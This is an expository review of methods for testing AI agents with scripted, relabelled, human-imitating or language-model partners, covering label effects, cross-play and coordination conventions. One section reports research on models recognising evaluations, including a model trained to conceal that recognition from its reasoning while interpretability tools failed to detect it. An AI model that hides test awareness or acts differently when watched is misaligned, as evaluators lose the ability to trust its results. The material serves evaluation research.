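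Relabelling is an easier way to vary the partners. In a game where two players earn a point by pulling the same one of ten equivalent levers, an evaluator can turn a partner that always pulls lever 3 into ten different partners by renaming the levers. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) does this by translating what the focal agent sees and does, which leaves the partner's code unchanged. Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five interchangeable colours, allows 120 relabellings.

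Relabelling partners adds no variety if they never relied on the labels. To check whether they did, Hammond and colleagues measure how much a pair's score changes, on average, when they relabel one member. Even a large change shows only that the partners' conventions differ, since a relabelled partner is no more skilled or generous than the original. Language models may also favour "red" or "lever 1" because of the words themselves, in which case the labels are not equivalent for the focal agent, even if they are interchangeable under the rules of the game.

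### Partners that can follow a lead

A partner that never departs from one convention can show whether the focal agent follows, but not whether it would lead. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses two kinds of test partner. One kind is hand-written and sticks to a single convention. The other is trained as a best response to a limited set of the hand-written partners, so it can follow some conventions but not all. The ceiling for a trained partner is the best return the pair could reach with any convention that partner knows, so the focal agent doesn't lose points for a convention its partner can't follow.

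In one game, two agents earn points by meeting at the same landmark, and some landmarks pay more than others. Agents from four training methods scored between 92.6% and 96.1% of the ceiling with single-convention partners, and the range widened to between 74.2% and 88.8% with adaptable partners. Agents from the older methods often settled for the first meeting place that worked. Agents from the new method kept going to the most valuable landmark to see whether the partner would follow, and gave up if it didn't. When every landmark paid the same, agents from all four methods scored above 96% with both kinds of partner.

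Adaptable partners were not always needed to distinguish the methods. In a simpler matching game with unequal payoffs, the new method also beat the runner-up when each partner followed a single convention, 59.7% to 47.8%.

### Copies of human players

If the focal agent will work with people, the evaluator may want partners that act like people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four such partners for Hanabi from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live. They first trained networks only to predict the human player's next move. When three copies of such a network played together, they scored zero in about 71% of games, because small departures from normal play led to situations that were rare in the human games.

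The second stage was reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the imitator. The quantity to minimise was

(1 − λ) × (reinforcement learning loss) + λ × (distance from the imitator)

where the distance compares the two policies' probabilities for each move and λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. Zero scores in three-player games fell to about 0.3%. In an added test, the researchers set λ to zero, and the resulting agents coordinated much worse with the human-like partners.

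Dizdarević and colleagues validated the partners in three ways:

- **Playing with the pure imitators.** The mixed teams scored much better than the imitators did alone, though some games still collapsed to zero.
- **Predicting human moves in games kept out of training.** In two-player games, the partners' most likely move was the human's move 63% of the time, which was 3 to 8 points less often than for the imitators.
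- **Comparing habits.** Human players in two-player games gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two partners did so on 45% and 48%.

These checks support the claim that the partners play like the people in the records, at least in ordinary positions. They provide weaker evidence about unusual positions, where the second stage of training has more influence. An uncooperative or confused focal agent will create such positions. The researchers left games against real people to future work.

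The records also come from a single community with its own conventions. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, averaged 5.4 out of 25 in two-player games without a description of those conventions in its prompt and 9.9 with one, so the missing description accounts for part of its low score. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that a network with fixed weights still reacts to the history of the game, so these partners, like reactive scripts, act differently with different focal agents. The researchers keep the partners on a server and allow each registered entry 1,000 games, to prevent developers from tuning agents to these partners.

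### Language models and replayed games

A language model can play roles that are hard to write as rules, such as a colleague who argues for a risky plan. Even if the evaluator fixes the model, prompt and settings, the messages differ between runs because the model samples them from a probability distribution. The model may also drift from its role in a long conversation, so the evaluator has to check the partner's messages as well as the focal agent's.

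An evaluator can remove the chance variation by having a language model write its decisions once as code. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for Overcooked in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, turning a model's reasoning into readable if/else rules that predict the partner's next action and choose a response. They tested the resulting program as the focal agent. Used as a partner, such a program would let an evaluator inspect every rule, but it would lose the flexible conversation that made a language model attractive.

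A replay need not fix every message. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, saved each game up to a chosen day and let the players respond afresh from there. They wanted to know whether the wording of a message changes how other agents act. Their setting was Werewolf, a game in which seven players talk and vote to find two hidden werewolves. The same language model played every seat. The procedure was as follows:

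1. Play 30 games and save the state at the start of each day.
2. Return to a saved day and choose one speaker. Rewrite all of that speaker's messages for the day, for instance in simpler or richer language, while keeping the content.
3. Let the other players discuss, vote and act at night in response.
4. Run the same day twice more with no rewriting, as a control.
5. Reuse the stored model responses up to the speaker's first rewritten message, so that the versions can differ only from that point.

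In the language experiment's controls, which were replayed with no words changed, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. Simpler language raised this by 2.1 percentage points, which could be chance. Without the controls, Li and colleagues would have seen about 16% of votes change and might have attributed this to the wording. Across 4,335 replays, no effect on votes or night actions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The same variation between identical replays would affect an evaluation that used this model as a scripted partner.

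Rewriting a message can change its meaning. Automatic checks rejected many faulty rewrites, and after two failures the game used the speaker's original words. This happened for 11% of messages in one blunt-speech condition and made any effect harder to detect. Two researchers also judged whether a sample of the politeness rewrites kept the original meaning, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Both thought the meaning had survived in just 8% of the indirect rewrites, and the team left that style out of the replays.

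### When the pool contains near-copies

Even good partners can give a misleading average if some kinds appear more often than others. Suppose agent X scores 10 with partner P and 2 with partner Q, while agent Y scores 6 with P and 7 with Q. With one P and one Q, Y leads on average, 6.5 to 6.0. If the evaluator adds two near-copies of P, X leads, 8.0 to 6.25.

The second average is the better forecast if three quarters of the partners in real use resemble P, and X has the higher average whenever that share exceeds five ninths. But it is a mistake to let the share depend on how many versions of P the evaluator happened to train.

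One remedy is to group near-identical partners, perhaps with the help of a best-response matrix, and give each group equal weight. This restores Y's lead of 6.5 to 6.0. However, the evaluator must decide how similar two partners have to be to count as one, and the weights no longer reflect how common each kind of partner is.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) avoids that decision for exact copies by using Nash averaging. This method treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks agents to get a high score and an opponent picks partners to keep it low. The weights are the opponent's best mix of partners. Here the mix is 5/9 on P and 4/9 on Q, which gives X and Y 6.44 each, and any exact copies of P share the 5/9. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) develops another method that copies can't distort. It notes that the problem also matters for language models, because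 evaluators test them on a wide variety of prompts.

Nash averaging has drawbacks. It has turned Y's lead into a tie, and the evaluator no longer controls the weights. The weights also depend on which agents take part. If a third agent scores 7 with P and 7.5 with Q, the weight on P rises to about 0.65 and X's score rises from 6.44 to 7.18, even though X has played no more games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method that ignores copies gives evaluators no way to mark some tasks as more important, and that the final ratings may depend on only a few tasks. Small differences between near-copies can also shift the weights abruptly.

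Judging each agent by its worst partner also makes copies irrelevant, and it favours Y by 6 to 2. This method suits a safety test in which one badly treated partner matters more than a good average. But it ignores every other result, and the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. The evaluator should normalise the scores first, or a partner that no agent can do well with will decide every agent's result.

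Separate results for each partner are usually the most useful for measuring a disposition. Seeing X's scores of 10 and 2, an evaluator can ask what differs between P and Q. Scores within a mixed pool can vary widely. In one Overcooked kitchen, Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 147.5 points for an older method, with a standard deviation of 73. However, separate results give no single ranking and need more data. If an evaluator splits 400 runs evenly over four partners, the standard error of a rate near 50% is 5 percentage points for each partner, compared with 2.5 for the whole pool.

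## What the tested model knows or guesses about its partners

Changing how the prompt describes a scripted partner can change the tested model's behavior, even if the script stays the same. Suppose a script sends Model A the same requests under two prompts. Model A answers 40% of them when the prompt calls the sender "a program" and 70% when it calls the sender "a person." The 30-point difference comes from the label. If the prompt doesn't identify the partner, the model may still guess from the partner's wording or persistence, and that guess can have the same effect.

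### Three ways a label can work

A partner's label can change what the model expects the partner to do, how much weight the model gives the partner's payoff, or whether the model believes the situation is real.

Expectation and concern are hard to tell apart, as the trust game shows. The model holds some money and may send any of it to a partner. The evaluator triples whatever it sends, and the partner returns a share r of the tripled amount. Each dollar sent therefore gains the model 3r − 1 dollars and the partner 3(1 − r). If the model values a dollar for the partner at α dollars for itself, sending is worthwhile when

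(3r − 1) + α × 3(1 − r) > 0

A model that expects 40% back and gives the partner's payoff no weight values each dollar sent at 0.20. A model that expects only 25% back but gives the partner's payoff a weight (α) of 0.2 values it the same, since −0.25 + 0.45 = 0.20. If a model sends more when the partner's label changes from "program" to "person", either the share it expects back (r) or α may have risen.

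The formula doesn't account for a model that suspects it is being tested, because such a model may choose whatever it thinks a grader wants. It could also behave worse than usual because it assumes nobody in a simulation gets hurt.

### Labels that change expectations

Some of the cleanest evidence comes from a game where the players have nothing to share. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models guess a number from 0 to 100. The guess closest to two-thirds of the average won. If the others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all reason that far, the best guess drops to 22, and if all players reason this way about each other without limit, it reaches 0.

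The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you", and each model guessed 50 times under each description. No opponents actually played, so differences in their moves could not have affected the guesses. Among the 21 models that clearly distinguished between opponents, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. The average guess was slightly lower against "AI models like you" than against other AIs.

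Kim takes the models' lower guesses against AI opponents as evidence of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models expect AIs to reason further than people do. Concern for the opponents is unlikely to explain the lower guesses, because a low guess helps the guesser only if the others also guess low.

Changing what a model expects of its partner doesn't always change its behaviour. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour. In one version, models earned a reward only if their answer matched another player's, and in the other, only if it differed. The usual prompt called the other player "another LLM". One variant called it an identical copy, and a second called it another person.

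The models' written reasoning about the other player changed with the label, but their results hardly did. The "copy" label raised the matching rate by 1.7 percentage points when the goal was to match and lowered it by 2.0 when the goal was to differ. The "person" label had even smaller effects, and none of these four average effects was statistically significant. One likely reason is that an obvious answer suits any partner. When the models tried to match on a positive number, for example, 78.8% of answers were 1. A label may therefore change what a model believes about its partner without changing its choices. Models without step-by-step reasoning, however, became significantly better at differing when the prompt said they faced a copy.

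### Labels that change more than expectations

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave six models this game with stakes from $10 to $10,000. They changed only a few words to describe the other player, who again did not exist, as a person or an AI.

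When the models proposed on their own behalf, the label "person" raised the average share offered by 32.5 percentage points for the small Llama 3.2 and by 20 for a DeepSeek model. It lowered the share by about 22 points for the larger Llama 3.3. A generous offer looks like concern for the other player, but the models' explanations mostly dealt with the risk of rejection, which is an expectation. (The explanations may not reflect how the models actually chose.)

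The responder's role in the game removes that ambiguity. A responder earns more by accepting any positive offer than by rejecting it, whoever made the offer, so it doesn't need to predict its partner's behavior. Yet labeling the partner a "person" raised Llama 3.2's minimum acceptable share by about 43 points and lowered Llama 3.3's by about 25. The label must have affected something other than expectations, perhaps a rule about fairness or an imitation of how people respond in published experiments.

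In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) combined several of these comparisons in the trust game. They first trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents. The "prosocial" copies read that AI users mostly try to help others, and the "antisocial" copies read that AI users mostly exploit others. The results therefore show how labels can affect a model with strong prior beliefs, and ordinary models may react less.

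Each copy had $10 and saw a written record of the partner's past exchanges, which was the same under every label. After ten exchanges in which the partner had returned a good share, the antisocial copies sent $7.30 to "a person" but only $3.70 to a regular user of AI assistants. The prosocial copies sent about $8.60 to either. In separate calls, each copy estimated how much it would get back if it sent the full $10. Both groups expected about $15 from the AI user, so their stated expectations can't explain why one group sent that partner more than twice as much as the other did. Less concern for the partner or greater caution about risk might explain the difference. A model's forecast may also have little to do with its choice.

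In another version, a random device with the same record decided how much the other participant returned. After a record of poor returns, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 when a person decided and $7.19 when the device did. The other participant received the rest of the money in both cases, so indifference to that participant's payoff can't explain the gap. The copies may have expected the device to do better than its record, or they may have avoided giving a person the chance to exploit them. After antisocial training, copies of a second model, OLMo, also sent more to the device ($3.50) than to the person ($1.50), but the gap was smaller.

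### Models told that they are playing themselves

In the public goods game in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two models each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed lowered the contributor's total by 0.2 points and raised the partner's by 0.8. A model might contribute because it gives the partner's points more than a quarter of the weight it gives its own, because it expects the partner to reciprocate, or to learn how the partner responds.

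The prompts told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompts also told each model to put collective welfare first, told it to put its own payoff first, or did neither. The table shows how much contributions changed on average when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent, for games in which both players had the same instruction.

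| Model | Both "collective", original prompts | Both "selfish", original prompts | Both "collective", reworded prompts | Both "selfish", reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, the label made "collective" models less generous and "selfish" models more generous. These effects nearly disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's identity every round and no longer asked for reasoning. They describe the differences as slightly less pronounced, which seems to understate a fall from 3.0 points to 0.1. The fall is a reason to doubt explanations of the original effects, such as that a selfish model trusts its copy to see the benefit of cooperating while a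 cooperative one becomes wary. Because they made all three changes together, the results don't show which one mattered.

The opponents were also live models that saw the same kind of label, so from round 2 onward each model was reacting to moves the label had affected. Only the round 1 contributions avoid this problem. In the original version, three of the four models already differed by 2 to 3 points in that round. A scripted partner would have kept the later rounds comparable too.

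The repeated reminders may have made the model suspicious. In a few games, Claude Sonnet 4 remarked on how often the rules reappeared, once counting "the SEVENTH reminder". Such remarks were rare, but they show that a prompt meant to strengthen a label can draw attention to the experiment.

### How often models recognise a test

Estimates of how well models recognize tests depend heavily on whether the evaluator asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of conversations from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with newer models from the same company scoring higher. The paper treats these scores as an upper bound on what models notice without being asked,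 provided that they answer honestly.

Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower bound on how often it notices tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked after the interaction, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so an evaluator who relied on them would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

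How often models spontaneously mention a test also varies by task. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, the rate was 19% when a model responded once and 6% when it kept acting on new information. The *SayDo* figures cover hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced most of the mentions.

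That model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but an obviously dangerous scene could also have prompted both the suspicion and the care. In one episode, a model guessed that the test called for pouring a liquid, and it poured the liquid. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments that added or removed such thoughts. In some, this changed how often models took covert actions, while others found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

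Examining a model's internal activity can't yet settle whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. They then tried three kinds of tool for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted the symbol. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was assessing mentioned testing so often.

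### Famous experiments

A model may also know the specific experiment, since its training text describes many classic studies and their results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) examined this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. About a third of Asch's real participants went along with the actors. In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer before the tested model replied. The prompt either named the Asch experiment or presented the task as routine.

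| Model | Textbook task, routine | Textbook task, named | Invented task, routine | Invented task, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

The percentages show how often each model gave the group's wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B sometimes stated the correct answer before switching to the group's, so in those cases it had not simply misjudged the lines. The model may have inferred from the experiment's name what a participant is supposed to do, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. The results from the routine versions show that a high score in the named version is poor evidence of a general tendency to conform. They don't show whether a model recognised the experiment, because it could have done so and still answered correctly.

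Naming an effect in the prompt did not always change the result. The same model showed almost no sunk-cost effect (the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent) whether or not the prompt named it.

The prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and the dictator game are well known. An evaluator can keep a game's payoffs and put them in an unfamiliar story, but the new story may change more than how familiar the game is, so using several different stories is safer.

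### Partners who know the script

Psychologists who study human dialogue have a similar problem with confederates, people who pose as participants but work for the experimenter. Like scripted partners, confederates give every participant the same treatment. However, Kuhlen and Brennan argued in 2013 that a partner who knows the script behaves differently from a naive one, and that this can change how the real participant behaves. For example, a confederate who has heard the same directions thirty times may never need anything explained, so the speaker may start explaining less.

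A scripted asker can reveal that it is scripted by requesting a fact and then acting as though it had known the fact all along. A tested model could reasonably conclude that answering is pointless, and its low answering rate would then reflect a correct belief about the script. The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the script only the information its role would have and making its later moves depend on the answers it receives. If a language model plays the partner, its prompt should leave out the purpose of the test.

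Writing style alone can reveal whether a partner is human. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people exchanged descriptions with a partner in a game and later said whether they thought the partner was human. The share who thought so was 84% with a human partner, 12% with an ordinary GPT-5 partner, and 59% with a GPT-5 partner prompted to write short descriptions and shorten them as the game went on. Language models might pick up the same cues, and would then find it hard to believe the label "person" on a partner that writes like a chatbot.

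### Disclose, stay silent or mislead

The evaluator has to decide what to say about the partner, and the choice limits what the result can show.

| What the prompt says | What the evaluator can conclude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is a program (true) | How the model treats a known program | It may treat people or other models differently |
| Only "another player" | How the model acts on its own guess | Two models may guess differently |
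| A person or a program, with stated odds (true) | How the model acts under that uncertainty | The effect of each identity stays mixed |
| The partner is a person (false) | What the label changes when the moves stay the same | The model may not believe it |

Telling the model that its partner is scripted is honest and makes the results easy to interpret, but it may remove the behaviour under study, since there is little reason to weigh the payoff of a few lines of code. Saying nothing about the partner suits tests of agents that will meet unidentified partners in real use. However, it makes models harder to compare, because one may treat the partner as a person and another may treat it as a copy of itself.

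Misleading labels make the cleanest comparison if the tested model believes them. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played the prisoner's dilemma against language-model agents that the experimenters introduced as a person, a rule-based program or a language model. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) labelled some human players as AI. Its researchers checked whether participants remembered the labels, asked whether they had doubted them, and told everyone the truth afterwards. The first two steps are easy to repeat with language models. Telling a model the truth afterwards does little if it keeps no memory of the test. Later models may also learn of the deception from published accounts in their training data and doubt such labels.

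Using real partners with true labels avoids deception, but the partner's moves then change along with the label. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compares people who play with a human to people who play with an AI, so any difference between the groups combines the effects of the partner's identity and its moves. An evaluator can separate these effects by comparing only choices made before the partner's first move or after identical histories.

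*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) used another way to avoid deceiving participants. Some participants were told only that they faced "an opponent", which was either a human or one of two AIs. Others were told, truthfully, that they had an even chance of facing either of two types of opponent. Because the description stayed the same in the first condition, comparing results across its three opponents shows the effect of the opponent's conduct.

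### Checks to build into the test

The evaluator crosses the label with the behaviour by running each script under each label. In this invented example, each cell shows the share of requests answered in 100 runs, with one request per run.

| Label | Script that returns help | Script that never helps |
|---|---|---|
| "A person" | 90% | 60% |
| "A program" | 85% | 25% |

The label makes a difference of 5 points with the helpful script, which could easily be chance, and 35 points with the unhelpful one. These effects differ by 30 points, with a standard error of about 8. This model seems to tolerate unhelpfulness from people more than from programs, which a single average label effect of 20 points would have hidden.

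To find out what the tested model believes, the evaluator can copy the conversation up to the moment of choice and ask the copy what the partner will do next, who the partner is, and whether the situation is a test. Asking in the main run could change the choice. The copy's answer shows what the model can work out when asked, but the model may not have considered the question in the original run. Answers can also depend on how the question is worded, so several differently worded questions are safer than one. On two sets of tasks in the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 identified at most 5% of the conversations as tests when asked about their motivation and more than 89% when asked about their origin.

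An evaluation should vary the surface wording and the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The game removes expectations about the partner's reply, so it seems a good measure of concern for the other player. The study used eight system prompts and ten neutral wordings of the task, with ten repetitions of each.

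Most models usually split the money equally, and short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." made little difference. A longer system prompt that DeepSeek uses for its own model made several models markedly more generous, including models from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" for the currency. A label effect found with only one prompt could easily be the result of similar incidental wording.

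Running each prompt more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from its wording. If a model's true rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over ten wordings has a standard error of nearly 5 points from the wording alone. Using the same ten wordings under both labels cancels much of that variation. The evaluator can then calculate the label effect for each wording and check whether it usually has the same sign.

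## Cross-play: telling incompatible conventions from poor teamwork

Two agents can each be good at a task and still fail together because their conventions differ. An evaluator can check for this by comparing their cross-play scores with each agent's self-play score. Each partner's policy stays fixed during the test, as a script does, but nobody chose what that policy would be.

### The matrix of pairings

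The two seats in a game often have different jobs, so each training run produces two policies, one per seat. Let J(A₁, B₂) be the average score when run A's policy takes the first seat and run B's takes the second. The evaluator measures J for every pairing of a first-seat policy with a second-seat policy. These are invented results for three runs.

| | A in second seat | B in second seat | C in second seat |
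|---|---|---|---|
| A in first seat | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| B in first seat | 8 | 21 | 6 |
| C in first seat | 17 | 5 | 19 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 20, and the other six cells average 9.7, a gap of 10.3 points. But no pair scores close to 9.7, because A and C work well together and neither works with B.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formulas. The cross-play score of two runs is the average over both ways of seating them:

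XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

For A and B this is (4 + 8)/2 = 6. With S runs, the summary scores are

mean self-play = (1/S) × the sum of XP(i, i) over all runs

mean cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of XP(i, j) over all i ≠ j

gap = mean self-play − mean cross-play

Testing both seatings matters because an agent may send clear signals but misread its partner's. Averaging the two scores hides that difference, so the full matrix is worth publishing. For n players, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues average over every way of assigning n runs to n seats (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025).

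### Hanabi and Other-Play

The problem became well known through the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and score up to 25 points by building coloured stacks in order. In 2019, learning programs that scored 20 or more with the partners they had trained with often scored close to zero with each other.

A year later, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrated the difficulty with a game of ten levers. Two players earn a reward if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play training settles on one of the nine, since they pay the most, but a program from another run will probably have settled on a different one. Two such programs match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out from the payoffs, so it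 is the best choice with an unfamiliar partner.

Other-Play trains agents to find such choices. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the score the two policies get together. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over random relabellings φ that leave the rules unchanged. A partner that favours one of the nine equal levers then seems to favour a different one in each episode, and the relabelling leaves only the 0.9 lever in place. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the five colours.

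The researchers trained 12 models with each of four methods, one for each combination of four network designs and three random seeds, and ran 10,000 games for each pairing. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest learning method for the game. "Card prediction" is an extra training task in which the network predicts whether a card is playable or safe to discard.

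| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

These methods score about the same in self-play, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, so the clashes weren't only about what each colour means. Other-Play's relabelling of colours also leaves some private signals intact. One program trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

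Later work suggests that much of the problem came from ordinary training settings. Forkel and colleagues changed the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. After training, each agent took its most probable move. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased two-player cross-play scores in Hanabi from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores stayed near 24.5. With four players, cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10. A low cross-play score may therefore reflect the choice of a single training setting.

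The same treatment did not work in a simulated version of Yokai, another cooperative card game, where the gap closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents barely learned to play. Agents that play equally badly with everyone have no gap, so an evaluator should report both means as well as the difference between them.

### How different are the strangers?

Most cross-play tests pair runs of the same code that differ only in their random seeds. Pairing separately written implementations of one training method is a harder test, and pairing agents trained by different methods is harder still. Success on one test may not carry over to a harder one.

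The Other-Play study included a small test with people. Its comparison program, trained by ordinary self-play, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with runs that differed from it only in seed, but averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. The Other-Play program averaged 15.75 with the same people and scored higher than the comparison program on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties. The comparison program's fairly high score across seeds was a poor guide to how it would do with humans.

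*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a more favorable result for simulated driving policies trained with five seeds and tested in all 25 pairings. Success rates between different seeds stayed within the variation seen in self-play. This is good evidence against seed-specific conventions, but it doesn't show how the policies would perform alongside cars trained by another company.

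Ideally, several teams would each implement a training method from its published description and test their agents together. This is expensive, so in August 2026 Wolski and colleagues simulated it by varying details of the code, such as network type, learning-rate schedule and weight initialisation. They made 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai and trained each with eight seeds, giving 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations with self-play scores below 5. For the remaining 11, the mean cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations.

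This supports the usual practice of testing only across seeds, though less firmly than the two means suggest. The 95% interval for the score within implementations runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so the data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.3 points in either direction. All the variants also came from one team, which may have resolved an ambiguity in the method the same way each time, while separate teams might resolve it differently.

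Discarding weak implementations is reasonable, because an incompetent program would lower cross-play scores even without a clash of conventions. But this removed half of the implementations, so the finding covers only those that already play well alone. A developer who applied a looser standard might release one that doesn't fit the pattern. Wolski and colleagues also used only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm, and they leave other cases open.

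Wolski and colleagues use each seed in only one pairing per implementation, a method that applies beyond their study. Eight seeds make 28 possible pairings, but each seed appears in seven of them, so one bad seed lowers seven scores at once. If a pair's score is simply the sum of a contribution from each seed, treating the 28 scores as independent gives a standard error about a third of its true size. In this simple case, four pairs that share no seeds estimate the mean as precisely as all 28, and the ordinary formula for the standard error is valid for them.

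In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the others. Wolski and colleagues warn that under the usual scheme such seeds enter a disproportionate number of pairings. At least one weak seed would appear in 18 of the 28 pairings, but separate pairs drawn at random would include one just as often on average. Drawing separate pairs therefore corrects the estimate of uncertainty but doesn't change the expected mean. If the mean depends on a few weak seeds, the remedy is to use more seeds.

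### From a pair to one agent

An off-diagonal score measures how two agents perform together. If A and B score 4, A may have sent a misleading signal, B may have misread a sensible one, or each may have followed a good convention that the other didn't know. Swapping their seats won't show which explanation is right, because the score still depends on both policies.

An evaluator could next average an agent's scores over many partners. Suppose the evaluator tests three candidates with a pool of ten partners, seven of which use a "left" convention and three a "right" one. Compatible pairs score 20 and incompatible pairs score 2.

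| Candidate | With "left" partners | With "right" partners | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, uses "left" | 20 | 2 | 14.6 |
| Skilled, uses "right" | 2 | 20 | 7.4 |
| Weak with everyone | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The two skilled candidates are equally good, but they rank differently because one's conventions are less common in the pool. That candidate ranks even below the weak player.

An agent's average score across partners supports a claim about how it plays with that kind of partner, provided every candidate meets the same partners in the same seats. The broader claim that an agent is a poor teammate in general requires low scores throughout its row of the cross-play matrix, including with its own training partner. A few high scores among many low ones suggest incompatible conventions instead.

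Sorting the cross-play matrix reveals groups of policies with compatible conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) trains 320 policies with Other-Play for each of two small lever games, runs every combination for 256 episodes, and sorts the policies into classes whose members work well together. Other-Play produced more than one class, so agreeing on a training method does not guarantee agreeing on a convention.

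### Cat and Dog

Language models add a complication because they can use the meaning of words to choose a convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests this with a game simple enough to work out by hand. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can then stop for 0.5 points or guess the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. The players share one score.

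If both take the light to mean "cat", they earn 10 every time. They also earn 10 if both take it to mean "dog". If they use opposite conventions, every guess is wrong and they get −10. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Let p be the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice intends. If Bob always guesses, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If an unknown partner is equally likely to use either convention, p is ½ and the signal is worth 0 on average. The signal beats removing the wall only if p is above ¾.

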